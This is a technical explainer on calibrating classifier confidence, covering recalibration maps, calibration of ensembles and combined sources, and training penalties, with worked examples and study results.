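The temperature halves ECE but leaves the other four bands underconfident by 4 to 7 percentage points. The two lowest were already slightly underconfident, and a single temperature can't lower high confidences while raising low ones. Minimizing log loss over all 1,000 cases gives T = 1.62, a compromise that leaves the top band slightly overconfident and ECE at about 0.035.

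### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a constant:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Platt scaling multiplies the old log-odds by a and adds a constant b. It was designed for classifiers that output a raw score instead of a probability, and for those the score replaces the old log-odds. When b = 0, it is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. For the 1,000-case table, log loss is lowest at a = 0.456 and b = 0.385. The constant is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so it probably reflects more than noise. The ECE of 0.006 is still too optimistic because it was measured on the same cases used to fit a and b.

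In this example the map applies to the probability that the verdict is correct, so it can't change the verdict. Analysts often apply Platt scaling to the probability of a fixed positive class instead, and the constant then moves the point where the verdict switches. With a = 1 and b = 0.385, a 45% probability of illness becomes 55%, and the verdict changes from "healthy" to "ill". This may raise accuracy if the classifier was biased towards "healthy", but that needs checking. *Mix-n-Match* (Zhang, Kailkhura and Han, 2020) counts Platt scaling among the maps that preserve accuracy because its curve always rises. A rising curve keeps the patients in the same order, from least to most likely to be ill, but it is guaranteed to keep the verdicts only if the same curve is applied to the probability of every class and the results are then rescaled.

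### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression fits new probabilities to the outcomes without assuming a particular curve. It minimises the squared difference between the two, provided that a higher original confidence never gets a lower new one. The usual algorithm puts the observed accuracies in order of confidence and merges neighbours whenever accuracy falls as confidence rises. In the 1,000-case table, accuracy rises from band to band, so nothing needs merging. If accuracy in the 0.70s band had been only 64%, below the 66% in the 0.60s band, the algorithm would have merged the two and given all 250 cases a new confidence of 64.8%, their combined accuracy.

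Isotonic regression produces a step function. Cases on the same step get the same probability even if their original confidences differed, so the method can lose some of the ranking between cases. If all of the most confident verdicts in the fitting data happen to be right, the top step is exactly 100%.

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy in its band, so it can represent accuracy that falls as confidence rises, which an increasing curve can't. In DeGroot's example of two experts, the average forecast is 1/4 in one case, 1/2 in six and 3/4 in nine, and the event always happens in the first and last groups but never in the middle one. Temperature scaling can't correct this pattern. Isotonic regression merges the two lower groups and gives them a probability of 1/7. Histogram binning gives the three groups 1, 0 and 1, which is right every time. However, it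 treats random dips in accuracy the same as real ones.

### Which corrections keep the chosen class

With three or more classes, analysts usually fit a separate isotonic or histogram map for each class and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier gives 45% to viral pneumonia, 40% to bacterial pneumonia and 15% to healthy. If the map for viral pneumonia lowers 45% to 35% and the other maps change nothing, the prediction changes from viral to bacterial pneumonia.

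Huang and colleagues compared their method, h-calibration, with 20 others on 15 image-classification tasks with 10 to 1,000 classes. For each task, they divided the calibration error after correction by the error before it, then averaged these ratios. A value of 0.39 means 39% of the error remained on average. The table shows the chosen-class ECE for some of the methods.

| Method | Ratio, equal-width bands | Ratio, equal-count bands | Average effect on accuracy |
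|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.39 | 0.39 | None |
| Vector scaling (a factor and constant for each class) | 0.49 | 0.49 | Lowers it |
| Matrix scaling (also mixes the classes' scores) | 0.57 | 0.70 | Lowers it |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.59 | Lowers it |
| Histogram binning | 0.68 | 1.14 | Lowers it |
| Spline calibration (a smooth flexible curve) | 0.27 | 0.29 | Lowers it |
| DIAG (a flexible map that keeps the classes in order) | 0.27 | 0.25 | None |
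| h-calibration | 0.21 | 0.24 | None |

Temperature scaling did better than several maps with many more parameters. With hundreds of classes, a map for each class has few examples to learn from, which probably explains much of the difference. The results for DIAG and h-calibration suggest that one temperature is not always enough, and that a more flexible map can leave verdicts unchanged. Huang and colleagues selected different versions of h-calibration for different kinds of calibration measure, so no single fitted map achieved all of its best scores, and the exact size of its lead is somewhat uncertain.

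Zhang, Kailkhura and Han give a general method for calibrating probabilities without changing the chosen class, which applies one strictly increasing function to the probabilities of all the classes and then rescales them. Isotonic regression fits this method if all the classes share one curve and each flat step gets a tiny upward slope. Sharing a curve also reduces the number of labelled cases needed, since 1,000 cases with ten classes provide 10,000 probabilities for fitting it. However, a single curve can't correct for errors that differ between classes.

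### When a flexible map is worth its labels

A flexible map has less systematic error but more noise. The next table gives rough estimates of the average ECE remaining after fitting each map to a new sample of labelled cases, assuming the accuracies in the 1,000-case table are the true ones.

| Map | Fitted numbers | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
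| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Histogram binning, five bands | 5 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.007 |

With 100 labels, histogram binning is no better than leaving the confidences alone, because its lowest bands contain only ten cases each. It overtakes temperature scaling at about 430 labels, but it needs about 10,000 to match Platt scaling, whose curve happens to suit this classifier. Temperature scaling improves little beyond 1,000 labels, since its remaining error comes from the shape of its curve.

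*Mix-n-Match* reports the same pattern for real image networks. Temperature scaling improved quickly with the first labels and then stalled, while isotonic regression started badly but kept improving as labels were added. According to scikit-learn's guide, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling once there are roughly 1,000 cases. The guide recommends Platt scaling for small samples, but warns that its curve may not fit when one class is much rarer than the other.

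There are also compromises between the two. One can apply temperature scaling first and isotonic regression to the result, so that the flexible map has less left to correct. Another option, ensemble temperature scaling, mixes three sets of probabilities:

p = w₁ × (temperature-scaled) + w₂ × (original) + w₃ × (equal for all classes),

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. It has only three more parameters than temperature scaling and keeps the chosen class.

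Builders with too few labels to set any aside can use cross-validation, which fits the recalibration map to each classifier's predictions on cases left out of its training. scikit-learn's default method trains several classifiers on overlapping parts of the data, recalibrates each one and averages their probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that averages of differing calibrated forecasts tend to be underconfident. The effect is probably small here because the classifiers share most of their training data, but it is a reason to check the calibration of the final average.

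### Sources, combination or both

A combined classifier can be recalibrated by correcting each source before the combination or by correcting the combined output. Correcting only the sources is not enough. In the clinic example, both tests are already calibrated, so recalibrating them does not reduce the error that the combination rule introduces. Applying a temperature to the output can remove that error. A temperature of 0.5 corrects the tests' average when they are independent and agree, and a temperature of 2 corrects the sum of their log-odds when one test copies the other.

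Deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of separately trained neural networks, provided early evidence of this problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) trained image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tried averaging and temperature scaling in different orders.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
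| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of corrected networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average of uncorrected networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Correcting the networks individually more than doubled the ECE of their average. The uncorrected networks were overconfident, and averaging had offset some of that overconfidence. Once the networks were calibrated, their average was underconfident.

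Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why an average of calibrated networks can be underconfident. The average's confidence in its chosen class is the mean of the probabilities that the networks give that class. Each network gives its own chosen class at least as much probability, so the average can't be more confident than the networks are on average. In Rahaman and Thiery's test, the corrected networks had an ECE of 0.021, so their mean confidence was at most 72.9%. Their average was right 78.4% of the time, so it was underconfident by at least 5.5 percentage points. If averaging calibrated networks raises accuracy, the average is therefore underconfident by at least that gain unless a later step corrects it.

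Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecular graphs, tables and news articles. On the images, giving each network its own temperature improved the individual networks but worsened the ensemble's ECE. A single temperature chosen for the whole ensemble improved ECE on three of the four tasks, often only modestly, and could worsen it on the molecular graphs. When they instead stopped training at the point that was best for the ensemble, temperature scaling added no significant benefit. A builder should therefore measure the combined classifier's calibration first, since it may not need correcting.

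Fredsgaard and Schmidt applied their shared temperature to each network before averaging, which can change the verdict. Suppose three sources give probabilities of illness of 99%, 35% and 35%. Their average is 56%, so the verdict is "ill". A temperature of 0.5 changes them to nearly 100%, 22% and 22%. The average falls to 48%, and the verdict becomes "healthy". Applying the temperature after averaging avoids this, and both studies found that the two approaches performed about equally well.

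Recalibrating the sources can still help when a fixed rule combines them. If one source is very overconfident, it dominates a sum of log-odds, and no correction of the output can recover the evidence from the others. Recalibration also helps when the classifier must sometimes rely on one source because the others are missing. But if a logistic regression combines the sources' log-odds, applying temperature or Platt scaling to each source first is redundant. These methods only scale and shift the log-odds, which the regression's weights and intercept can already do.

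### Calibrated confidence as a weight

In *Representation Before Weighting*, Gah and Owusu (2026) tested whether calibrated confidence is a good way to decide how much influence each source gets when recognizing objects in 3D scans of rooms. They used two sources. RegionPLC labels every point of the scan, and SAM3 labels regions of photographs, which the system projects onto the scan. They fitted the confidence corrections on 156 rooms and tested them on another 156. ECE fell from 29.2% to 1.5% for RegionPLC and from 43.3% to 0.7% for SAM3.

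Weighting each source by its calibrated confidence did not improve the combination. It scored 34.5, compared with 34.9 for a plain average, on a measure of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, balanced between common and novel classes. The difference is small, so it is better read as no benefit than as harm. Changing the combination rule to an equally weighted logarithmic pool had a larger effect, raising the score to 36.2.

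Gah and Owusu explain that a calibrated confidence measures how often a source is right, whereas fusion also depends on which classes each source supports and how the sources' errors are related. The formula that turns confidence into a weight matters too. One version ignored any source whose estimated chance of being right was below 50%, although with 200 classes a source that is right 40% of the time can still be valuable. That version scored only 27.8, and removing the cut-off raised the score to 33.3.

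The study does not show that source calibration is useless, because the system used the calibrated confidences only as weights and did not change the class probabilities it averaged. Gah and Owusu also did not measure the calibration of the combined output, so their results don't show whether the weighting made its confidence more trustworthy.

### Correcting before and after combining

Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, recalibrate at both points. They put the same mathematics problem to a language model five times, with prompts that range from cautious to highly confident, and each reply contains an answer and a stated confidence. The method then works in four steps:

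1. A Platt map corrects each stated confidence. The five prompts have separate constants b but share one slope a.
2. Each answer collects evidence from the replies that gave it, weighted by their corrected confidence and by the learned reliability of the prompt. A further option, "none of these answers is right", collects evidence when confidence is low.
3. The method chooses the answer with the largest share of the evidence.
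4. A second Platt map turns that share into a probability that the answer is correct.

The last step, applying the second map, is essential. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.428 without it and 0.028 with it. Accuracy was 89.1% both times, because the second map is applied after the answer is chosen. The ECE without it could be so large because an answer's share of the evidence is not the frequency with which such answers are correct. If the error was all underconfidence, the chosen answers had an average share of about 46%.

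The value of the first map is less clear. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that ignored the stated confidences, counted how often each answer occurred and applied only the final map. Across three models and three sets of problems, this simpler version had the lower ECE in four of nine comparisons, and its accuracy was never more than about one percentage point lower. The stated confidences helped to rank answers by reliability in some tests, but no version used them without the first map, so the tests can't show how much that map adds. With Qwen on GSM8K, a still simpler method did better than DirEAG. It took the most common of five answers to an ordinary prompt, used the share of votes as its confidence, and was 92.6% accurate with an ECE of 0.017. But on a harder set of problems, the same method had an ECE of 0.213, against 0.056 for DirEAG.

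Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, apply their correction only to the accumulated evidence. Their system, GLEAN, checks the diagnoses of an AI agent that examines a patient's record step by step. At each step, a language model rates how well the agent's action fits a clinical guideline. GLEAN converts the ratings into log-odds and adds them up, giving later steps more weight. A Bayesian logistic regression fitted to 100 labelled diagnoses then turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct.

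With Qwen2.5-7B, this final step reduced ECE from 0.223 to 0.036 and barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.855 to 0.857. AUROC had already risen from 0.650 without guidelines, mostly because of better evidence.

GLEAN also shows that a good correction can become outdated. In a version with three guidelines per diagnosis, the system gathered extra evidence on uncertain cases but kept the old regression. AUROC rose from 0.914 to 0.947, but ECE also rose, from 0.042 to 0.070, probably because the regression had been fitted to totals without the extra evidence. The correction also depends on the share of correct diagnoses, which was set at half in the test. If the agent were right 80% of the time and the ratings behaved as before, a stated 50% should be 80%, and the regression would need a new constant. Pooling the three diseases may also hide errors. The version with an overall ECE of 0.036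 had ECEs of 0.050, 0.064 and 0.093 on the individual diseases, although smaller samples explain part of the increase.

### Choosing a correction

Since only the final output reflects the overlap between sources, it is the place to start:

1. Freeze the sources and the combining rule. Divide the labelled held-out cases into one set for fitting the correction and one for testing it.
2. Make a band table of the combined output. If noise could explain the gaps, leave the confidences alone.
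3. Fit a temperature after the combination. Keep it if it lowers log loss on the test set.
4. If the remaining gaps have opposite signs at high and low confidence, or one class is consistently too probable, try Platt scaling. For a fixed positive class, compare accuracy before and after.
5. With more than about 1,000 fitting cases, try isotonic regression on the temperature-scaled output. Keep it only if it lowers log loss on the test set again.
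6. Compare the signed gaps for complete and incomplete cases, and for cases where the sources agree and disagree. Where a gap is clear and the group is large enough, fit a separate correction for it.
7. If the errors come mainly from one source with extreme probabilities, recalibrate that source and then refit the final correction.

Very small fitting sets can work, but not reliably. Rahaman and Thiery fitted an ensemble's temperature on 100 different sets of 50 photographs. ECE averaged 0.033, compared with 0.139 for an uncorrected ensemble, but its standard deviation was 0.019. Setting aside too many labels also has a drawback if the sources could have trained on them. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually got the most competitive results by reserving 1–5% of the training data.

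| Correction | Labels for fitting | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 50–100 at least, preferably several hundred | The top band improves but lower bands become underconfident, or T changes a lot when refitted to a different sample |
| Platt scaling | Several hundred, with enough cases of the rarer class | Gaps remain in the middle bands, or accuracy falls after verdicts change |
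| Isotonic regression | More than about 1,000 | Log loss is much worse on the test set than on the fitting set, or many cases get exactly 0% or 100% |
| Histogram binning | About 400 per band for a standard error of 2 points at 80% accuracy | The corrected values change markedly when the band edges move |
| Separate maps for classes or groups | The number above for each class or group | Small groups get erratic corrections, or accuracy falls |

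The fitted map applies to one version of the classifier and one mix of cases. Replacing a source, changing a prompt or adding evidence calls for a new fit. If the mix of cases keeps changing and correct answers become known soon after each prediction, an online method such as MARGIN can update the correction after each result.

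## Adding a calibration penalty to training

Recalibration corrects a finished classifier. The alternative is to make calibration part of the training:

total loss = classification loss + λ × calibration penalty.

The classification loss is usually log loss. The calibration penalty grows with miscalibration, and the penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. In a combined classifier, the penalty usually applies to the combined output. Training can then adjust the combining rule and any sources that are neural networks trained at the same time, but it can't change a source such as a blood test or a commercial language model.

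Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it already favours true probabilities. *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain, 2018) explains why large neural networks trained on it can still be overconfident. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can keep lowering its log loss by pushing its confidence towards 100%. That confidence is too high on new cases, where the network makes more errors. Training still needs the classification loss alongside a calibration penalty, because a classifier that always outputs the base rate has no calibration error to penalize.

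### Why banded ECE is a poor penalty

A neural network learns from small batches of cases. For each batch, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works best if small changes in the weights cause small, smooth changes in the loss.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can jump when a case crosses a band edge, especially in a small batch. Suppose a batch contains a right verdict with 79% confidence and a wrong one with 81%, and a band edge lies at 80%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.21 and 0.81, so ECE is their average, 0.51. If the wrong verdict's confidence falls to 79%, both verdicts share a band with an accuracy of 50%, and ECE drops to 0.29. This jump can't be predicted from the slope of the loss. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues point out in *Soft Calibration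 Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021) that band membership has a slope of zero inside a band and no defined slope at its edges.

Inside a band, ECE still changes with the mean confidence, so the conclusion that nobody can train on banded ECE is slightly too strong. But its gradient with respect to confidence is the same for every case in the band and doesn't shrink as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy closes, so training can overshoot and then reverse. Correctness causes another jump, because accuracy doesn't change until the true class overtakes the leading one.

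Small batches add noise to the penalty. In batches of 128 cases, even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences in the earlier 1,000-case table would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so much of the penalty would be due to chance.

*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) describes training with a penalty based on banded ECE. With fixed bands, the penalty destabilized the training of an ensemble but not of a Bayesian network. Drawing the band edges at random many times and averaging the results stabilized the ensemble's training.

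### The batch gap

The simplest way to avoid bands is to treat the whole batch as one. Liang and colleagues proposed this penalty in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020):

penalty = |mean confidence − accuracy|.

Here is a batch of four predictions:

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome | Outcome minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right (1) | +0.05 |
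| 2 | 0.95 | Wrong (0) | −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.55 | Right (1) | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Right (1) | +0.45 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The penalty is zero because the mean confidence equals the accuracy. But only one of the two high-confidence predictions is right, along with both low-confidence ones. If each pair has its own confidence band, ECE is 0.45. If every batch looked like this, the classifier would be badly miscalibrated and the penalty would not correct it.

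If prediction 4 is wrong, accuracy falls to 0.50 and the penalty rises to 0.25. To reduce the penalty, training pushes all four confidences down with equal force, even though prediction 3 was right with a confidence of only 55%. The batch gap therefore suits a classifier that is overconfident everywhere or underconfident everywhere, but is poorly suited to a combined classifier that is overconfident when its sources agree and underconfident when they don't.

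*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes two later refinements. One replaces the absolute value with a Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero, so its gradient shrinks as the gap closes. The other, MDCA, extends the comparison to every class.

### MMCE

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain's penalty, maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), compares predictions in pairs. If eᵢ is the outcome minus the confidence for prediction i, and cᵢ is its confidence, then for a batch of N cases

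MMCE² = (1/N²) × sum over all pairs of eᵢ × eⱼ × exp(−|cᵢ − cⱼ|/0.4).

The sum also pairs each prediction with itself. The last factor, the kernel, is 1 for two predictions with the same confidence and shrinks as the difference between their confidences grows. If it were always 1, MMCE would equal the batch gap. With the kernel, errors of opposite sign cancel fully only when the predictions have the same confidence.

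In the batch of four, the errors sum to −0.90 for the confident pair and +0.90 for the hesitant pair. The kernel between the pairs is exp(−0.4/0.4), or 0.37. MMCE² is therefore (0.81 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.81 × 0.37)/16 = 0.064, and MMCE is 0.25, although the batch gap was zero. Training on MMCE lowers the two high confidences and raises the two low ones.

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain prove that MMCE is zero only for a calibrated classifier, and that with this kernel it never exceeds the true ECE. Their best results, however, came from a weighted version that gives the correct and incorrect predictions in a batch equal total weight, because networks make fewer errors on training data than on new cases.

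The proof doesn't carry over to the weighted version. Suppose every verdict has 80% confidence and 80% are right. The right verdicts have an error of +0.2 and the wrong ones −0.8. The weighted version gives the two groups equal total weight, so the errors add up to −0.6 and the weighted MMCE is 0.6, although calibration is perfect. It would reach zero only at a confidence of 50%. The weighting can offset the overconfidence that comes from memorizing training cases, but it can also make a well-fitted classifier underconfident. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) still includes the weighted version in the training loss, and smooths the confidence and correctness scores to give it a usable slope.

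In 2018, MMCE's advantage over cruder penalties was that it kept more predictions at high confidence. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained with MMCE made 72% of its predictions with about 99.7% confidence. Temperature scaling left 40% at a similar level, and a penalty on confident predictions left 7% at 96.9%. MMCE added no more than 10% to the running time. However, the kernel width of 0.4 is a choice, and Lane calls the choice of kernel arbitrary. A wider kernel makes MMCE more like the batch gap, while a narrower one compares each prediction with few others.

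### Soft bands

Karandikar and colleagues keep the bands but let each case belong partly to several of them. A case with confidence c belongs to band k with the share

share = softmax(−(c − centreₖ)²/T),

where the softmax runs over the bands and the temperature T sets how blurred they are. With ten bands and T = 0.01, a case at 80% confidence belongs 44% to each of the two nearest bands and 6% to each of the next two. Moving it from 79% to 81% changes its share in the lower band from 48% to 39%, and its share in the upper band by the same amount in the other direction. The calculation then uses these shares in the ordinary ECE formula. As T approaches zero, the bands become hard again.

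This penalty lowers confidence in overconfident regions of the scale and raises it in underconfident ones, so it would also detect the problem in the batch of four. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) objects that the penalty smooths band membership but still lets accuracy jump between 0 and 1, and proposes a version that smooths both. *ESD* (2023) objects on more practical grounds that a builder must choose the number of bands and the temperature as well as λ, and proposes a penalty that doesn't need the first two settings.

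Karandikar and colleagues also studied a penalty that encourages a network to be certain when right and uncertain when wrong. The original form made ordinary networks badly calibrated. It was meant to reduce the number of predictions that were both wrong and certain, but it weighted each one by 1 minus its confidence, so a network could lower the total by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Removing that weight and replacing the hard cutoff between certain and uncertain with a gradual one produced the most effective of the four penalties they compared. A builder should check a new penalty for this kind of flaw, for example by working out what it does to a single wrong prediction.

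### The kernel density estimator

Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022), estimate the true frequency at each prediction from the other predictions in the batch. For two classes, with p the probability of the positive class and Y the outcome,

frequency at pⱼ = (sum of k(pⱼ, pᵢ) × Yᵢ)/(sum of k(pⱼ, pᵢ)), over all i other than j.

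The kernel k gives nearby predictions more weight in estimating the outcome frequency at pⱼ. The penalty is the average absolute or squared difference between this frequency and pⱼ, so training moves each probability towards the outcomes of its neighbours. With three or more classes, the kernel compares whole lists of probabilities, so the penalty addresses full-vector calibration. On simulated data with four and eight classes, the kernel estimate approached the true error as cases were added, while the banded estimate was still poor with 20,000 cases. A training batch is far smaller, so the penalty is noisy at each step.

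The squared version also makes clear what a calibration penalty does. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, so

Brier score + λ × calibration = (1 + λ) × calibration + refinement.

The training loss already rewards calibration, and the penalty makes calibration count for more than refinement. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, if λ were above about 7.6, the classifier that reported 90% for everyone would have a lower total loss than the overconfident one that reported 99% and 70%, even though only the overconfident one can tell easy patients from hard ones.

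### Penalties on memorized cases

All these penalties share a weakness when calculated on training cases. If the network gets every training case right, the best-calibrated confidence on those cases is 100%, so the penalty pushes confidence towards 100%, as log loss does. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain acknowledge that MMCE can't prevent overfitting in that situation.

One remedy is to calculate the penalty on held-out cases. *Meta-Calibration* trains the network with the ordinary loss and uses a smoothed ECE on held-out data to set the strength of its regularization, such as how strongly training shrinks each weight. If a combined classifier's sources are already trained, a simpler remedy is to fit only the combining rule, with the penalty, on cases that were not used to train any of the sources.

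### Setting each band's target to its accuracy

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, avoid jumps by separating measurement from training. They study language models trained on human preferences between answers, which tends to make the models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Sort all the training questions into bands by the model's confidence, and measure the accuracy of each band.
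2. Train the model further with a penalty equal to the mean squared difference between its probabilities and a target. The target for the chosen option is its band's accuracy, and the other options share the rest.

If the verdicts in a band have 96% confidence and 86% are right, the target for all of them is 86%. The target stays fixed during the second step, which avoids sudden jumps, and it comes from the whole training set instead of one batch. Because right and wrong verdicts in a band have the same target, the penalty corrects confidence without teaching the model which answers are wrong. The targets depend on training accuracy, so they would rise towards 100% if the model memorized the questions.

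The largest improvement came from fine-tuning rather than the penalty. Fine-tuning one Llama 3.1-based model on 3,000 questions reduced its ECE from 0.195 to 0.024, and Xiao and colleagues found similar results with and without the penalty. They reserved the penalty for heavier fine-tuning, which raises accuracy further but harms calibration.

### Rewards for stated confidence

When a language model states its confidence, the number is part of the text, and reinforcement learning offers a direct way to train it. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and a program checks the answer and returns a reward. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score:

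reward = Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a probability q equal to p. The expected reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. At p = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.64 if the model states 0.8 and 0.60 if it states 1.

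Both terms are necessary because Y doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the model could get a perfect score on the Brier term by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The scoring rule also matters. If log loss replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would receive about −0.30 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier term, the honest answer would average 0.04.

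This reward scores one answer at a time, so it needs no bands or batch averages. It calibrates the model that receives it, but not a vote among several such models. To calibrate the combination, a developer would have to apply this reward to the model or program that reads the other answers and states the final confidence.

### Indirect penalties

Some training methods discourage high confidence without measuring calibration. Wang gives formulas for the common ones:

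- Label smoothing, with K classes and a smoothing level α, sets a target of 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each of the others.
- Focal loss multiplies the log loss of each case by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class. Cases that the classifier already gets right with high confidence then count for little.
- An entropy bonus subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal.
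- L2 regularization adds a multiple of the squared weights, which favours smoother models with less extreme outputs.

The first three change the probability that minimizes the loss. The table shows this probability for a two-class problem in which the true probability is 80%, assuming the classifier doesn't overfit.

| Loss | Optimal probability |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 80% |
| Log loss with label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 77% |
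| Log loss with an entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 78% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 63% |

These methods improve calibration only to the extent that they offset overconfidence from another cause. When there is little overconfidence, they create underconfidence, and averaging several sources trained this way can increase it. Anyone using them should therefore check the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in the combined output. The strength of the effect is also hard to set. Liang and colleagues note that results with entropy regularization are very sensitive to its weight.

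L2 regularization has a stronger theoretical basis. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, studied two-class models trained on squared error plus λ times the squared size of the model. Smooth calibration error is the largest average of h(p) × (Y − p) that any slowly changing function h between −1 and 1 can produce. They prove that on the training data

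smooth calibration error ≤ √(λ + optimization error),

where the optimization error is how far training stopped short of the lowest possible loss.

Suppose a smooth recalibration map could lower a model's squared error by more than λ. If the model family is flexible enough to include the corrected model, training could have reached a lower total loss by choosing it, because its penalty is at most λ higher. Smooth recalibration can therefore lower a fully trained model's squared error by at most λ. The square of the smooth calibration error can't exceed that reduction, so it is also at most λ.

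With λ = 0.01 the bound is 0.1, but the bound for new cases has further terms. In the most favorable example Fujisawa and Futami work out, a kernel method with a single input, one of these terms is 30/√(nλ) for n training cases. With 10,000 cases and λ = 0.01 this term equals 3, although the error itself can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes nine million cases. The flexibility condition also fails for the same kernel with two or more inputs, where a bound that shrinks more slowly applies. The result explains why ordinary regularization helps calibration, but it doesn't guarantee low calibration error for any classifier of realistic size. In their simulations, too small a λ caused overfitting, and a very large one made kernel logistic regression output the base rate for every case, with almost no calibration error.

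### Socrates loss

*Socrates Loss* combines several of these ideas by giving the network an extra class, "unknown". The loss for one case is

−(1 − p)^γ × [t × log(p) + β × (1 − t) × log(u)],

where p is the probability of the true class and u that of "unknown". The first factor comes from focal loss. The target t starts at 1 and then follows a running average of the network's own past probabilities for the true class, so it stays lower for cases that remain difficult. The factor β is the highest probability of any wrong class minus u, or zero if that is negative.

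Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the network gives 50% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "unknown". Then β is 0.2, and training moves some probability to "unknown". Once "unknown" has a higher probability than every wrong class, β is zero and that part of the loss disappears. The network thus learns to assign probability to "unknown" instead of to a wrong class when it is uncertain.

The tests covered seven combinations of image set and network, with five training runs each. The table compares the average ECE with the lowest among six other training methods, excluding one that failed to learn the house numbers.

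| Images and network | Socrates loss | Lowest of the others |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| House numbers, VGG-16 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained vision transformer | 0.053 | 0.006 |

Socrates loss was clearly best in three rows and tied in one. In the last row, which covers the usual way of building an image classifier today, its ECE was about eight times that of the best method, and it left the network underconfident. The comparison may favour it slightly, because its two settings were tuned for these tests while the other methods used published settings where available. Every classifier in the study used only one source of evidence, so the tests can't show whether an "unknown" class helps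 when sources conflict.

### Penalties for several sources

Two penalties are designed for combined classifiers. In 2023, Ma and colleagues proposed penalizing a classifier if its confidence rises when it loses a source. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, penalize a combined confidence that is lower than a single source's. For M sources,

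penalty = (1/M) × sum of max(0, confidence of source i − combined confidence).

If a video network has 90% confidence, a motion network 60% and the combination 70%, the penalty is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. Training can reduce it by raising the combined confidence or lowering the video network's.

Both penalties are based on the assumption that more evidence should never make a classifier less sure. Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem from information theory that another source can't increase the uncertainty about the class, but the theorem holds only for the average over all cases. In the clinic with two independent tests, each 80% accurate, adding the second test reduces the average uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.54 bits. For the 32% of patients whose tests disagree, it increases the uncertainty to 1 bit, because the correct probability for them is 50%.

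A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore has a penalty of 0.3 for each patient with conflicting tests, or 0.096 on average across all patients. A classifier that reported 80% for each patient with conflicting tests would have no penalty, but its ECE would be 0.096. Liu and colleagues set λ to 2, which is large enough that wrongly reporting 80% gives a lower loss if the tests' own confidences are fixed. For a patient with conflicting tests, the total loss is 0.69 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.29 at a combined confidence of 50%, and 0.92 at 80%.

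In their own data, from four sets of action videos, the combined confidence fell below a single source's much more often when the verdict was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest conflicting signals as one explanation. If so, the drop in confidence is a valid warning that a penalty could suppress.

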